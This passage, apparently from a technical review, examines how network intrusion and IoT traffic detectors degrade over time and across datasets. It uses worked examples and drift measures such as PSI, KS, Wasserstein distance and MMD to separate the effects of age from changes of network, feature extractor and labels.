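The two detectors failed in different ways. From the first week to the third, the 2021 detector's recall barely changed, but its false-positive rate rose tenfold. The 2023 detector lost most of its recall, and by the last test it flagged a larger share of benign flows than of malicious ones. An operator tracking only recall would have thought the 2021 detector was stable after its first week, although by the end it flagged more than a third of benign traffic.

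The initial drop is the least certain part of the result. Day 0 used a random split, so the fall by day 7 combines the effect of the stricter test with any real change. Ordinary differences between days may also contribute. The 2021 tests were all on Mondays, like the training day, but the 2023 detector trained on a Saturday and its last two tests were on Sundays. The random split does not affect the changes between the later tests, which are large enough to show that a one-day sample is a poor basis for a detector on this link.

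### A slow decline followed by a collapse

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) tested 11 anomaly detectors on ten years of traffic from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University, which are decoy machines that record whoever tries to attack them. They trained the detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then measured AUC separately on other traffic from those years, traffic from 2011 to 2013, and traffic from 2014 and 2015. The table shows five of the detectors.

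| Method | What makes a record suspicious | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Distance from the centre of the training data, as a neural network represents them | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparser surroundings than its neighbours have | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to separate it from other records | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
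| COPOD | Extreme values compared with the training data | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | Large rebuilding error | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

By 2014–2015, ten of the 11 methods had an AUC below 0.5, meaning they ranked benign traffic as more suspicious than attacks. The other method, COPOD, performed about as well as guessing. Dragoi and colleagues found that the later attacks resembled the benign traffic of the training years. They suggest that one cause was a jump in DNS traffic's share of the total, from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

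A forecast from the early results would have been far too high. Deep SVDD's AUC fell only six points between the first two test periods. A straight line through those two scores predicts an AUC of a little over 0.8 for 2014–2015, but the actual value was 0.35. In the researchers' monthly results for another method, which adapts the BERT language model to traffic records, the ability to recognise benign traffic also declined slowly for years and then dropped suddenly.

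Honeypots are an extreme case, since they make no connections of their own and 89.5% of the records in this dataset are attacks. A home network has far more benign traffic, and of a different kind. The result is better evidence that performance can collapse suddenly after years of slow decline than that a collapse should be expected after four years.

### Why the curves give no common expiry date

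The time before a clear decline varies from a week to more than a year across these records, as the table shows.

| Study | Task | Training traffic | When the decline appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues, FlowXpert | Attack detection on a backbone link | One day | Within a week |
| Kolcun and colleagues | Device identification in a laboratory | Nine weeks | Within weeks |
| Azizi and colleagues | Device identification in a laboratory | Three months | After about six months |
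| Dragoi and colleagues | Anomaly detection on honeypots | About four years | In the next three years, for 9 of 11 methods |

The models with longer training periods kept their performance longer, plausibly because a longer recording contains more of the normal variation. But the studies also differ in task, network, features and scores, so the table cannot show that training length was the cause. The benefit also seems to have a limit, since two or three years of backbone traffic worked better than longer histories.

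This evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed rule, such as retraining every 90 days. That interval would have been far too slow for the FlowXpert detectors and unnecessary for the six device types that Azizi and colleagues' model still recognised after two years. An operator needs a curve of performance over time, measured on the network the detector protects.

### From a curve to a review interval

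An operator with several months of recordings can estimate how long a detector may run before someone should review it:

1. Set a limit, such as the number of false alarms that the staff can handle in a day.
2. Train detectors on several successive periods, with the same settings and the same method of choosing the threshold.
3. Test every detector on each later month and arrange the results both by age and by calendar date.
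4. Find the earliest age at which any detector breaks the limit.
5. Schedule the review before that age, with enough time to label traffic, retrain the detector and check the replacement.

In an invented example, a network carries 100,000 benign flows a day and its staff can handle 300 false alarms a day, so the false-positive rate can be at most 0.30%. The operator trains four detectors, each on three months of benign recordings. The table shows their false-positive rates in percent.

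| Training ended | April | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| April | – | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| May | – | – | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| June | – | – | – | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Typical values are too optimistic. In the fourth month after training, the median rate is 0.295%, just within the limit, but two of the four detectors have exceeded 0.40%. The detector trained until June exceeds the limit in its third month, so all four stayed within it only for the first two months. If labelling, retraining and checking take two weeks, the review should start six weeks after training. Even this may be too late for some future detector, because the four share much of their training data and are far from independent tests.

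The calendar dates suggest that operators could review detectors less often than every six weeks. All four detectors exceeded the limit in September, regardless of age, which points to a single event such as a firmware release. Before September, the false-positive rate rose by only about 0.02 percentage points a month, a pace that would have taken about 11 months to reach the limit. A review every six months would cover this slow rise, with an extra review whenever a vendor announces a major update. An operator who seldom hears about updates in advance should keep to the six-week schedule or check the false-positive rate continuously.

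Recall needs its own limit. The operator can check recall by running the detector on newly published attack captures at each review and whenever a security agency warns of a new kind of malware. New attacks appear at irregular intervals, so even a detector trained last week may miss one.

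## Separating the effect of age from a change of network, tools or labels

Few operators have years of recordings from their own network, so they may train a detector on an old public dataset and test it on a newer one. This test doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the two datasets usually come from different places. The network, the devices, the attack tools, the program that computes the features and the rules for labelling flows change along with the year, and any of these changes can lower the detector's score.

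The remedy depends on why the detector's performance fell. If the cause is the age of the training data, newer data should help. If the cause is a change of network, a newer dataset from another laboratory may do no better than the old one, and the operator needs recordings from the network that the detector will protect.

### Old office traffic tested on new IoT traffic

In *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models*, Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested five models, without retraining, on four public datasets collected between 2017 and 2024. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, macro-F1 was between 0.84 and 0.96. Models trained on enterprise traffic from 2017 lost as much as 0.20 to 0.27 in macro-F1 on IoT datasets from 2023 and 2024. In the transfer from enterprise to IoT networks, macro-F1 fell to between 0.69 and 0.78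 and the false-positive rate reached 0.30. On the invented network with 100,000 benign flows a day, that rate would produce 30,000 false alarms a day.

The loss of 0.27 over six years may reflect the change of network as well as age, because the models were trained on enterprise networks and tested on IoT networks. A smart plug that sends the same short message every minute would have looked unusual beside office traffic in 2017 too. The yearly average of 0.045 is therefore a poor measure of ageing. A better test would train the same models on enterprise traffic from 2023 and apply them to the same IoT data. If they also lost about 0.25, age would explain almost none of the drop.

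The results are still useful for choosing a detector that must cope with any kind of change. Tree-based ensembles lost only about 6 to 23%, and features that describe the intensity and timing of flows were more stable across datasets than features tied to particular protocols.

### Large losses without any ageing

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes an experiment in which the network changed but the data did not age. The researchers set up a web server, machines that logged in with correct passwords, and machines that guessed passwords with a program called Patator. They turned the packets into flow records with CICFlowMeter, a widely used feature extractor, and trained four models on traffic from a university campus. All four had a perfect F1 on the campus data, but F1 was between 0.56 and 0.66 when the researchers ran the same experiment across several cloud providers.

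Packets from almost all the benign campus machines had the same time to live (TTL), a counter that each router on the path lowers by one. The models therefore learned to treat other values as signs of an attack and raised false alarms on benign cloud traffic. The researchers then collected more varied traffic on the campus and slowed the password guessing. After two rounds of such changes, the models scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in the cloud.

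The change of network alone lowered F1 by 0.34 to 0.44, more than the 0.27 that Elangovan's models lost from a change of network and six years together. The comparison is rough, because the network-only experiment covered a single attack and used a different score, but it shows that a loss of 0.27 can easily occur without ageing.

Changing the attack tool also lowered the scores. When the researchers replaced Patator with Hydra, another password-guessing program, F1 on the campus fell to between 0.81 and 0.87 because the models missed more attacks. Training on both tools raised it to between 0.91 and 0.96. Lower recall on a newer dataset may therefore occur only because its makers used a different program for the same attack.

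Even datasets from the same institute can differ too much for a detector to transfer. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested four models on CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and corrected versions of both. The two original datasets are general network datasets recorded less than a year apart. They have similar attacks and come from the same feature extractor, but the first used 14 machines and the second 500 machines in Amazon's cloud. The models were nearly perfect on the dataset they had trained on, but did about as well as chance on the others, except for a few combinations of attack and dataset.

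Detectors can transfer poorly even when the attacks stay the same. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2022), in *Transferability of machine learning models learned from public intrusion detection datasets*, tested detectors trained on CICIDS2017 against a separate dataset with the same mix of denial-of-service attacks and some variants. They concluded that perfect scores on the public dataset may not transfer in practice. Verkerken found that the accuracy of anomaly detectors was also lower on a second, related dataset, by 25.63% on average.

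### IoT datasets of similar age

The same failure occurs between IoT datasets. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* gives the cleanest comparison because it starts from the original packets of MedBIoT, TON_IoT, Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023. The researchers ran each of three feature extractors on all four datasets, reduced the labels to benign and malicious, and removed addresses, ports and timestamps. They then trained four kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on the other three.

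Accuracy was about 0.9 when training and test data came from the same dataset and typically around 0.5 when they came from different ones, whether the features came from CICFlowMeter or Argus, another flow tool. Many models had high recall but very low precision, so they flagged much benign traffic. The paper describes its test sets both as balanced and as keeping their original mix of classes, so it is unclear whether an accuracy of 0.5 was as bad as guessing.

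Age does not explain this pattern well. The traffic in MedBIoT and TON_IoT was recorded in the same year, 2019. One of the better transfers was from MedBIoT to CICIoT2023, although they were recorded at least three years apart. These two datasets contain general IoT devices, while Edge-IIoTset focuses on industrial and edge equipment, so the type of network may matter more than the year.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, captured in 2021, and tested them on Gotham2025 and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, whose traffic dates from 2019. The models' F1 on attacks was 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham2025 and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL. Ageing cannot explain the worst result, because the WUSTL traffic is older than the training traffic.

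Part of the cause was that the datasets represent traffic differently. The models received only the transport protocol, four TCP flags and a broad category for each port. In Edge-IIoTset, 40.5% of attack traffic had no destination port, compared with 0.42% in Gotham2025 and 0.09% in the WUSTL data. The decision tree relied heavily on the destination port feature. The WUSTL data also lacked TCP flags, so the researchers filled those four columns with zeros.

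The share of attacks in the test data also changed the scores. Hakim and colleagues scored each target twice, once with its natural mix of classes and once with a sample they called balanced. WUSTL looked easier than Gotham2025 in the balanced samples but harder with the natural mix. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that the "balanced" samples contained about 37% attacks for WUSTL and 10% for Gotham2025, compared with natural shares of 7.3% and 10.6%.

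A program that flags every flow has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of flows that are attacks. This gives 0.54 and 0.14 on the two WUSTL samples. The decision tree scored 0.53 and 0.13, no better than flagging every flow, so the apparent change in difficulty came from the mix of classes.

In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset from 2015, and tested them on TON_IoT, then did the reverse. The random forest's accuracy was 95.1% and 99.8% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but 38.1% from the older dataset to the newer and 39.5% from the newer to the older. Logistic regression reached 77.8% accuracy on TON_IoT with 99.8% recall, but flagging every flow as an attack would have been right about 77.9% of the time.

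The losses were nearly equal in both directions, which a difference between the two networks explains at least as well as four years of ageing does. The models also used every available feature within a dataset but only seven shared ones across datasets. Without a test of those seven features within each dataset, it is unknown how much of the loss comes from having less information.

### Columns and labels that do not match

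Two datasets can have the same feature under different names. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes this problem with CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019. Both come from CICFlowMeter, but the same column is named "bwd_pkt_len_max" in one and "bwd_packet_length_max" in the other. Matching exact names gave 24 shared features, and a list of synonyms raised the number to 45. Exact matching alone would have discarded almost half the usable features, and the resulting drop in detection performance could be mistaken for ageing.

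Columns with the same name can also measure different things. One tool may count only payload in a column called "source bytes", while another includes the headers. For a flow of 100 TCP packets, the two values would differ by at least 4,000 bytes. A model that learned a threshold from the first tool's data would misjudge flows recorded by the second, even if the traffic were identical.

Researchers can measure the effect of the extractor by running the same packets through two programs. In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2025) processed packets from UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 with HERA, a tool that uses Argus to build flows. Models trained on the new versions consistently outperformed models trained on the original versions. They also relabelled the flows using documentation of the attacks, so the gain may come partly from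 better labels.

Labelling errors can account for a large apparent drop in a detector's performance on particular attacks. Cantone and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.67% of the labels in CIC-IDS2017 and 7.53% of those in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are wrong, with error rates above 75% for some attacks. A perfect detector would be scored as wrong on most flows with those labels. If only one of two datasets has such errors, a detector's score can differ between them even when its behaviour and the attack are the same.

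### When recalibration repairs one detector but not another

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* used the 45 matched features to test how well a detector transfers to a dataset about a year newer. A random forest learned to separate benign traffic from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then classified flows from two capture days of CIC-DDoS2019. Its MCC was −0.043 on one day and −0.078 on the other, slightly worse than guessing. The model labelled almost every flow benign.

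The author then tried recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it. The method, Platt scaling, takes some labelled flows from the new network and fits a curve that converts the model's score s into a probability:

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(a·s + b))

The curve's parameters, a and b, are fitted to the labels. The model raises an alarm when an attack is the more likely class, so changing the probabilities effectively moves the alarm threshold. The curve was fitted on the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each day's flows and tested on the rest.

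The table gives the results. The calibration error measures how far the model's stated confidence lies from its actual accuracy. The author sorted the predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gaps across groups, weighting each group by its number of predictions. The precision–recall area measures how well the scores rank the flows at all thresholds. It is averaged over both classes, and random ranking gives about 0.5.

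| Capture day | Labelled flows used | MCC | Precision–recall area | False-positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | −0.043 | 0.55 | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| A | 1% | 0.065 | 0.54 | 3.7% | 0.41 |
| A | 5% | 0.262 | 0.54 | 14.7% | 0.14 |
| A | 10% | 0.249 | 0.54 | 18.6% | 0.11 |
| B | None | −0.078 | 0.87 | 0.8% | 0.91 |
| B | 1% | 0.712 | 0.87 | 17.7% | 0.22 |
| B | 5% | 0.694 | 0.87 | 26.8% | 0.04 |
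| B | 10% | 0.693 | 0.87 | 26.8% | 0.02 |

The calibration error fell sharply on both days, but the detector became much better only on day B, when the model already ranked the flows well and only its threshold was wrong. On day A the ranking was barely better than random, and moving the threshold does not change the ranking.

A useless model can have a low calibration error. About 97% of the flows in CIC-DDoS2019 are attacks, so a model that gave every flow a 97% probability of being an attack would have almost no calibration error on that dataset, yet it could not distinguish attacks from benign flows.

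The recovery on day B would also be less impressive on an ordinary network. After recalibration with 10% of the flows, the model flagged 26.8% of benign traffic, up from 0.8%. On the invented network, that would be 26,800 false alarms a day. The rate probably rose because the curve was fitted to data that was mostly attacks, which moved the threshold towards raising more alarms.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a year's ageing. The training data included floods from the LOIC and HOIC tools, while most of the attacks in CIC-DDoS2019 bounce traffic off other servers to reach the victim. Both are labelled "DDoS", although their flows differ. The share of benign traffic also fell from about 38% to 3%. The author acknowledges that the test does not separate drift from this change of task. The two capture days are close in age, so age is a poor explanation for the gap between their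 ranking scores (0.55 and 0.87).

### Evidence against a steady decline

A detector's score need not fall steadily as traffic changes. Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026), in *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, tested anomaly detectors over time on CIC-IoT-2023, Edge-IIoTset and UNSW-NB15 and found no consistent decrease in performance. Some detectors stopped detecting attacks, some became oversensitive and others remained fairly stable. On Edge-IIoTset, the isolation forest had a recall close to zero, while an autoencoder and a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal traffic as a blend of bell-shaped distributions, detected attacks almost perfectly.

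This is good evidence that different detectors can react to the same change in opposite ways, and that an overall F1 can hide the difference. It is weak evidence about ageing over years, because the Edge-IIoTset recordings cover two days and those of UNSW-NB15 cover 31 hours. Carnier and colleagues' warning that single IoT datasets are too uniform to show drift also applies. The result therefore doesn't contradict the long declines on backbone traffic, but it does count against assuming that every detector loses a fixed amount of performance each year.

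### A test that isolates age

To isolate the effect of age, an experiment must vary the date of the training traffic and keep everything else as constant as possible. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends considering time coverage first when choosing a dataset, because no test method can make up for dates missing from the data. The table lists the controls and the explanations other than age that remain possible when a control is missing.

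| Control | How to apply it | What a drop could mean without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same site | Record at the same point in the same network throughout | The detector learned a feature of the old site, such as the campus TTL |
| Same devices | Keep the same units, let them update normally and log every version | The new network has different products |
| Same extractor | Keep the packets and compute all features with one version of one program | Columns are missing or have different meanings |
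| Same label rules | Relabel every period with the same rules | The labels changed, not the traffic |
| Same attacks | Repeat the original attacks with the original tools, and test new tools separately | The experimenters used another tool |
| Same attack share | Use a fixed mix of classes, or report recall and the false-positive rate separately | Precision and F1 changed because attacks became rarer or more common |
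| Recent control | Train the same model on recent traffic and test it on the same flows | The later traffic is harder for any model |
| Repeated windows | Test in many periods over at least two years | The test fell in an unusual week or season |

An invented example shows how much the controls can change the conclusion. Engineers record traffic in home A in 2022 and 2026, and in home B in 2026. They use the same extractor, attacks and mix of classes each time, then train one detector on each recording. The table shows the F1 scores on held-out traffic.

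| Training traffic | Home A, 2022 | Home A, 2026 | Home B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A, 2022 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Home A, 2026 | – | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Home B, 2026 | – | – | 0.94 |

The old detector scores 0.30 lower in home B in 2026 than in home A in 2022, but age accounts for only part of this loss. In home A, it scores 0.08 lower than the new detector on the same 2026 traffic, which is the loss that newer training data would recover. In home B, newer data from home A improve the score by just 0.05, and training on home B's own traffic adds another 0.24. The owner of home B therefore gains far more from a local recording than from a newer dataset recorded elsewhere.

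The control detector trained on recent traffic should have the same amount of training data as the old detector, or it may perform better because it had more examples.

Seasons are harder to control for than the other factors. A thermostat behaves differently in winter, and children at home during school holidays use televisions and speakers more. If a detector trained on data from October to December does worse in July, the cause may be its age or the summer. One year of tests cannot separate the two, because each month occurs only once. It is better to train one detector on data from October to December 2024 and another on data from the same months of 2025, then test both in March 2026. Both face the same change of season, but one is a year older.

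Repeated tests also protect against choosing an unrepresentative date. Azizi and colleagues tested device identification over two years, keeping the laboratory, the 21 device types and the extractor the same. The score partly recovered in late 2023, so a single test at the lowest point would have exaggerated the long-term loss. Their design is close to the one described here, but it includes no attacks.

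Even with the full set of controls, the engineers cannot tell which change on the network caused the loss. To test the effect of a firmware update, they can keep an identical camera on the old version and compare the two each month. The old software may leave that camera vulnerable, so it should be on an isolated network with access only to the servers it needs. If only the updated camera starts to cause false alarms, the update is the likely cause, but if both do, a change in the vendor's cloud service is more plausible.

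Operators who cannot afford every control should start with the original packets, from which they can recompute features and correct labels years later.

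## Measuring how far the traffic has moved

An operator can compare old and new traffic each week without the labelled attacks and multi-year recordings needed for an experiment that isolates the effect of age. The comparison measures input drift, the change in the feature distribution P(x). It can show that the traffic has changed, but not how many attacks the detector misses.

### The procedure

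The reference window is the older set of traffic and the current window is the newer one. The comparison has six steps:

1. Choose a reference window from a time when tests showed that the detector worked on this network.
2. Choose a current window of the same length that covers the same days of the week.
3. Compute the features of both windows with the same version of the same program, and leave out addresses and timestamps.
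4. Measure the distance between the windows for one feature at a time, separately for each type of device where possible.
5. Measure the distance for all features together.
6. Measure the same distances between pairs of past windows, and check whether the current distances lie outside the usual range.

A public training dataset is usually a poor reference for measuring drift. In one version of CICIoT2023, 97.7% of the flows were attacks, so almost any home network would seem to have drifted far from it on the detector's first day. Traffic recorded on the network during the detector's first weeks of service avoids this problem.

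### One feature worked by hand

Suppose the feature is the largest payload in a flow, and each size has its own bin. In the reference window, sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes each account for a quarter of the flows. In the current window, their shares are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 respectively.

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares bin by bin. If qᵢ is the reference share of bin i and pᵢ its current share, then

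PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses cumulative shares. If F(x) is the share of flows with a value of x or less, KS is the largest gap between the two windows:

KS = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|, over all values x.

| Largest payload | Reference share | Current share | PSI term | Reference share up to this size | Current share up to this size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
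| 100 bytes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.137 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 200 bytes | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 300 bytes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 400 bytes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.071 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The four terms add up to a PSI of about 0.23, and the largest gap gives a KS distance of 0.20. In real traffic each bin covers a range of sizes, so 0.20 is the largest gap at the bin edges, and the KS distance computed from the raw values could be as high as 0.45.

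The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves. Here that is (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15) × 100 bytes, or 50 bytes.

The three measures change differently if the largest payloads also grow. The next table keeps the current shares but replaces the 400-byte payloads with longer ones. The last bin has no upper limit.

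| Size that replaces 400 bytes | PSI | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 bytes (no change) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 50 bytes |
| 500 bytes | 0.23 | 0.40 | 90 bytes |
| 1,400 bytes | 0.23 | 0.40 | 450 bytes |

PSI misses any movement within a bin. If the smart plug's status messages shrink from 149 bytes to 122 and both sizes fall in the same bin, PSI is zero, although the change reverses the classification made by a tree that splits at 140 bytes. KS detects the movement but doesn't measure how far the values moved. The Wasserstein distance does, which makes it sensitive to a few extreme values. Ten firmware downloads of 100 megabytes among 100,000 small flows add about 10,000 bytes to the distance for the byte count, even if every other flow is the same. Taking logarithms of byte counts first reduces this effect. Dividing each distance by the feature's standard deviation in the reference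 window makes distances in bytes and milliseconds comparable.

The type of feature also limits the choice. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that KS needs values with a meaningful order, while PSI needs only the share of values in each group. The order of port numbers such as 80 and 443 has no useful meaning, so PSI is the better choice for ports and protocols.

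PSI is infinite when a bin has flows in one window and none in the other. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting anomalies at sea, avoids this by raising any share below one in a million to that value. This floor is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With ten equal bins, one of which becomes empty while the others share its flows equally, PSI is 1.16 with a floor of one in a million and 0.70 with a floor of one in ten thousand. Both are far above the usual alarm levels.

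Binning also causes problems for the many IoT features that take only a few values. The usual ten bins each hold a tenth of the reference flows, but if half the flows contain exactly six packets, several bin edges coincide. *Harbormaster* keeps only the distinct edges, so a feature may have fewer than ten bins. A feature that was constant in the reference window can end up with one bin, and its PSI is then zero whatever the new values are.

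### Why almost every difference is significant

A KS test converts the distance into a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. For windows of n and m flows, the distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 / √nₑ, where nₑ = nm / (n + m).

With 100 flows in each window, nₑ is 50 and the critical value is about 0.19, so the distance of 0.20 in the worked example is only just significant. With 10,000 flows in each window, the critical value is about 0.019, so a distance of 0.02 is significant.

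PSI also has critical values. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a proof that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when the underlying distribution has not changed. With B bins, the average PSI between two such windows of n and m records is then about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

| Flows in each window | Critical KS distance at 5% | Critical PSI at 5%, ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
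| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0034 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |

Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, where banks check whether their customers still resemble those in the data behind a scoring model. In a sample of 100,000 customers, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% and so rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, although few bankers would care about half a percentage point. A network operator with 100,000 flows a day has the same problem, because the test can flag a change in any feature even when the change is too small to matter.

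Many practitioners therefore use fixed cut-offs instead. A PSI below 0.10 counts as no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a small change and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. This scale comes from credit scoring, not network traffic, and Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute it to Lewis. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* uses the same cut-offs and calls them heuristic. On this scale the worked example, at 0.23, is a small change, though the share of 100-byte flows has fallen by more than half.

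The PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 do not depend on sample size or the number of bins. With ten bins and 100 flows per window, unchanged traffic has an average PSI of about 0.18 and exceeds 0.25 almost one time in five. With 10,000 flows per window, random variation almost never takes PSI above 0.01, so a value of 0.10 certainly reflects a real difference, though possibly a harmless one.

*Harbormaster* combines the two approaches. A feature counts as drifted if its PSI is at least 0.25, or if its PSI is at least 0.10 and its KS p-value is below 0.05. On a busy network the p-value condition has almost no effect, because nearly any feature with a PSI of 0.10 will also have a KS p-value below 0.05. With very small windows, the 0.25 PSI threshold would still produce many false alarms.

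Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest measures that do not depend on sample size. The simplest is the overlap, which is the sum over all bins of the smaller of the two shares and is easy to explain to a manager. It is 0.80 in the worked example and 0.995 in the bank-customer example.

### Comparing all features together

Testing many features one at a time will make some seem to have drifted by chance. If the 22 flow features that Azizi and colleagues used were independent, unchanged traffic would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level in 68% of cases. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.0023.

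The other problem is that the way features combine can change while the distribution of each feature stays the same. Suppose half of the reference flows upload and download little, and the other half upload and download a lot. In the current window, half of the flows upload little and download a lot, and the rest do the reverse. Uploads and downloads each have the same distribution as before, so PSI, KS and Wasserstein distance are all zero for both features, although no current flow has a combination found in the reference flows.

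Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two flows, such as k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If x stands for reference flows and y for current flows, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

In the upload and download example, if 0 stands for little traffic, 1 for a lot, and σ is 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within each window and 0.37 between the two windows. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.40.

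According to *Compress Then Test* (2023), a test of this kind can distinguish any two distributions, given a suitable kernel and enough data. But the number of calculations grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing two windows of 10,000 flows takes about 200 million similarity calculations, and comparing two of 100,000 takes 20 billion. Averaging the result over many small blocks of flows takes fewer calculations.

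*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes how a classifier can also measure the distance. Engineers label every old flow 0 and every new flow 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 50%. In the worked example, the best rule is to call a flow new if its largest payload is 300 bytes or more. This is right for 50% of the old flows and 70% of the new ones, so the accuracy is 60%.

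Randomly shuffling flows into training and test sets can exaggerate the distance between windows, just as it exaggerates a detector's score, because near-identical flows land in both sets. Training on some days of each window and testing on other days avoids this. With 20,000 test flows, even an accuracy of 50.6% is statistically significantly better than chance, so the accuracy is more informative than the p-value.

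The table compares the five measures on both examples. MMD² depends on the kernel, and the value for the payload example uses sizes in hundreds of bytes with σ = 1.

| Measure | Payload example | Upload and download example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.23 | 0 | Movement within a bin; changed combinations of features |
| KS | 0.20 | 0 | How far values moved; changed combinations |
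| Wasserstein | 50 bytes | 0 | Changes in most flows if a few huge values dominate; changed combinations |
| MMD² | 0.06 | 0.40 | Small changes when there are few flows or the kernel is unsuitable |
| Classifier accuracy | 60% | 100% | Differences that the chosen type of classifier cannot learn from the available flows |

The more general methods do not always detect more changes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) artificially altered two sets of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often several tests detected the changes at the 5% level.

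| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel, with Bonferroni correction | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on all pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier separating old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| KS on the image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The KS tests on single pixels did about as well as MMD, and the classifier needed more data to match them. The ranking may differ for traffic, because images have hundreds or thousands of pixels and flow records have only a few dozen features. In the one direct comparison for traffic, *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) tried MMD with several kernels on encrypted traffic and also found no benefit. They add that MMD makes it harder to trace a change to particular features. It is therefore reasonable to start with tests on single features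 and use a classifier to check for changed combinations.

### How much ordinary weeks differ

The critical values above assume that every flow is an independent draw from the same distribution. Flows from one television on one evening are far from independent, and weekdays differ from weekends, so ordinary variation, which can be measured from past windows, is larger than the formulas predict.

Soukup and colleagues studied a year of traffic from an Internet provider's backbone, using a model that identified the web service behind each flow rather than attacks or IoT devices. The drift score rose every weekend and sometimes almost reached the alarm threshold, but the model's performance hardly changed. An operator who compares a Sunday with a Wednesday will therefore tend to find weekend drift that disappears on Monday.

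The largest jump came in March, when the F1 score dropped sharply. Soukup and colleagues attribute it to changes in the network's monitoring equipment. The resulting change in the model's input was enough to harm it, even if users and services behaved as before. When many features drift suddenly, an operator should check for a flow exporter update before blaming the devices.

Suppose an operator compares each week's traffic with the previous week's. Over the past 20 weeks, the PSI was between 0.01 and 0.03 for the size of the first packet and between 0.08 and 0.30 for the total bytes, which vary more because a household watches more television in some weeks than in others. This week both features have a PSI of 0.15. Both have drifted slightly by the conventional cut-offs, but only the PSI for the size of the first packet is outside its earlier range.

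The measured drift also depends on the reference window. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* measures the distance from both the previous window and the first, because comparing only consecutive windows can miss slow drift. If the share of flows with large payloads rises from 25% by one percentage point a week, the PSI between consecutive weeks never exceeds 0.001. After 30 weeks the share is 55% and the PSI against the first week is 0.39. Comparing consecutive weeks is more useful for dating a sudden change. A firmware release in week 12 produces one large weekly value and then small ones, while the distance from the first week stays high, so its later values don't show when the change happened.

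### A case in which most features moved

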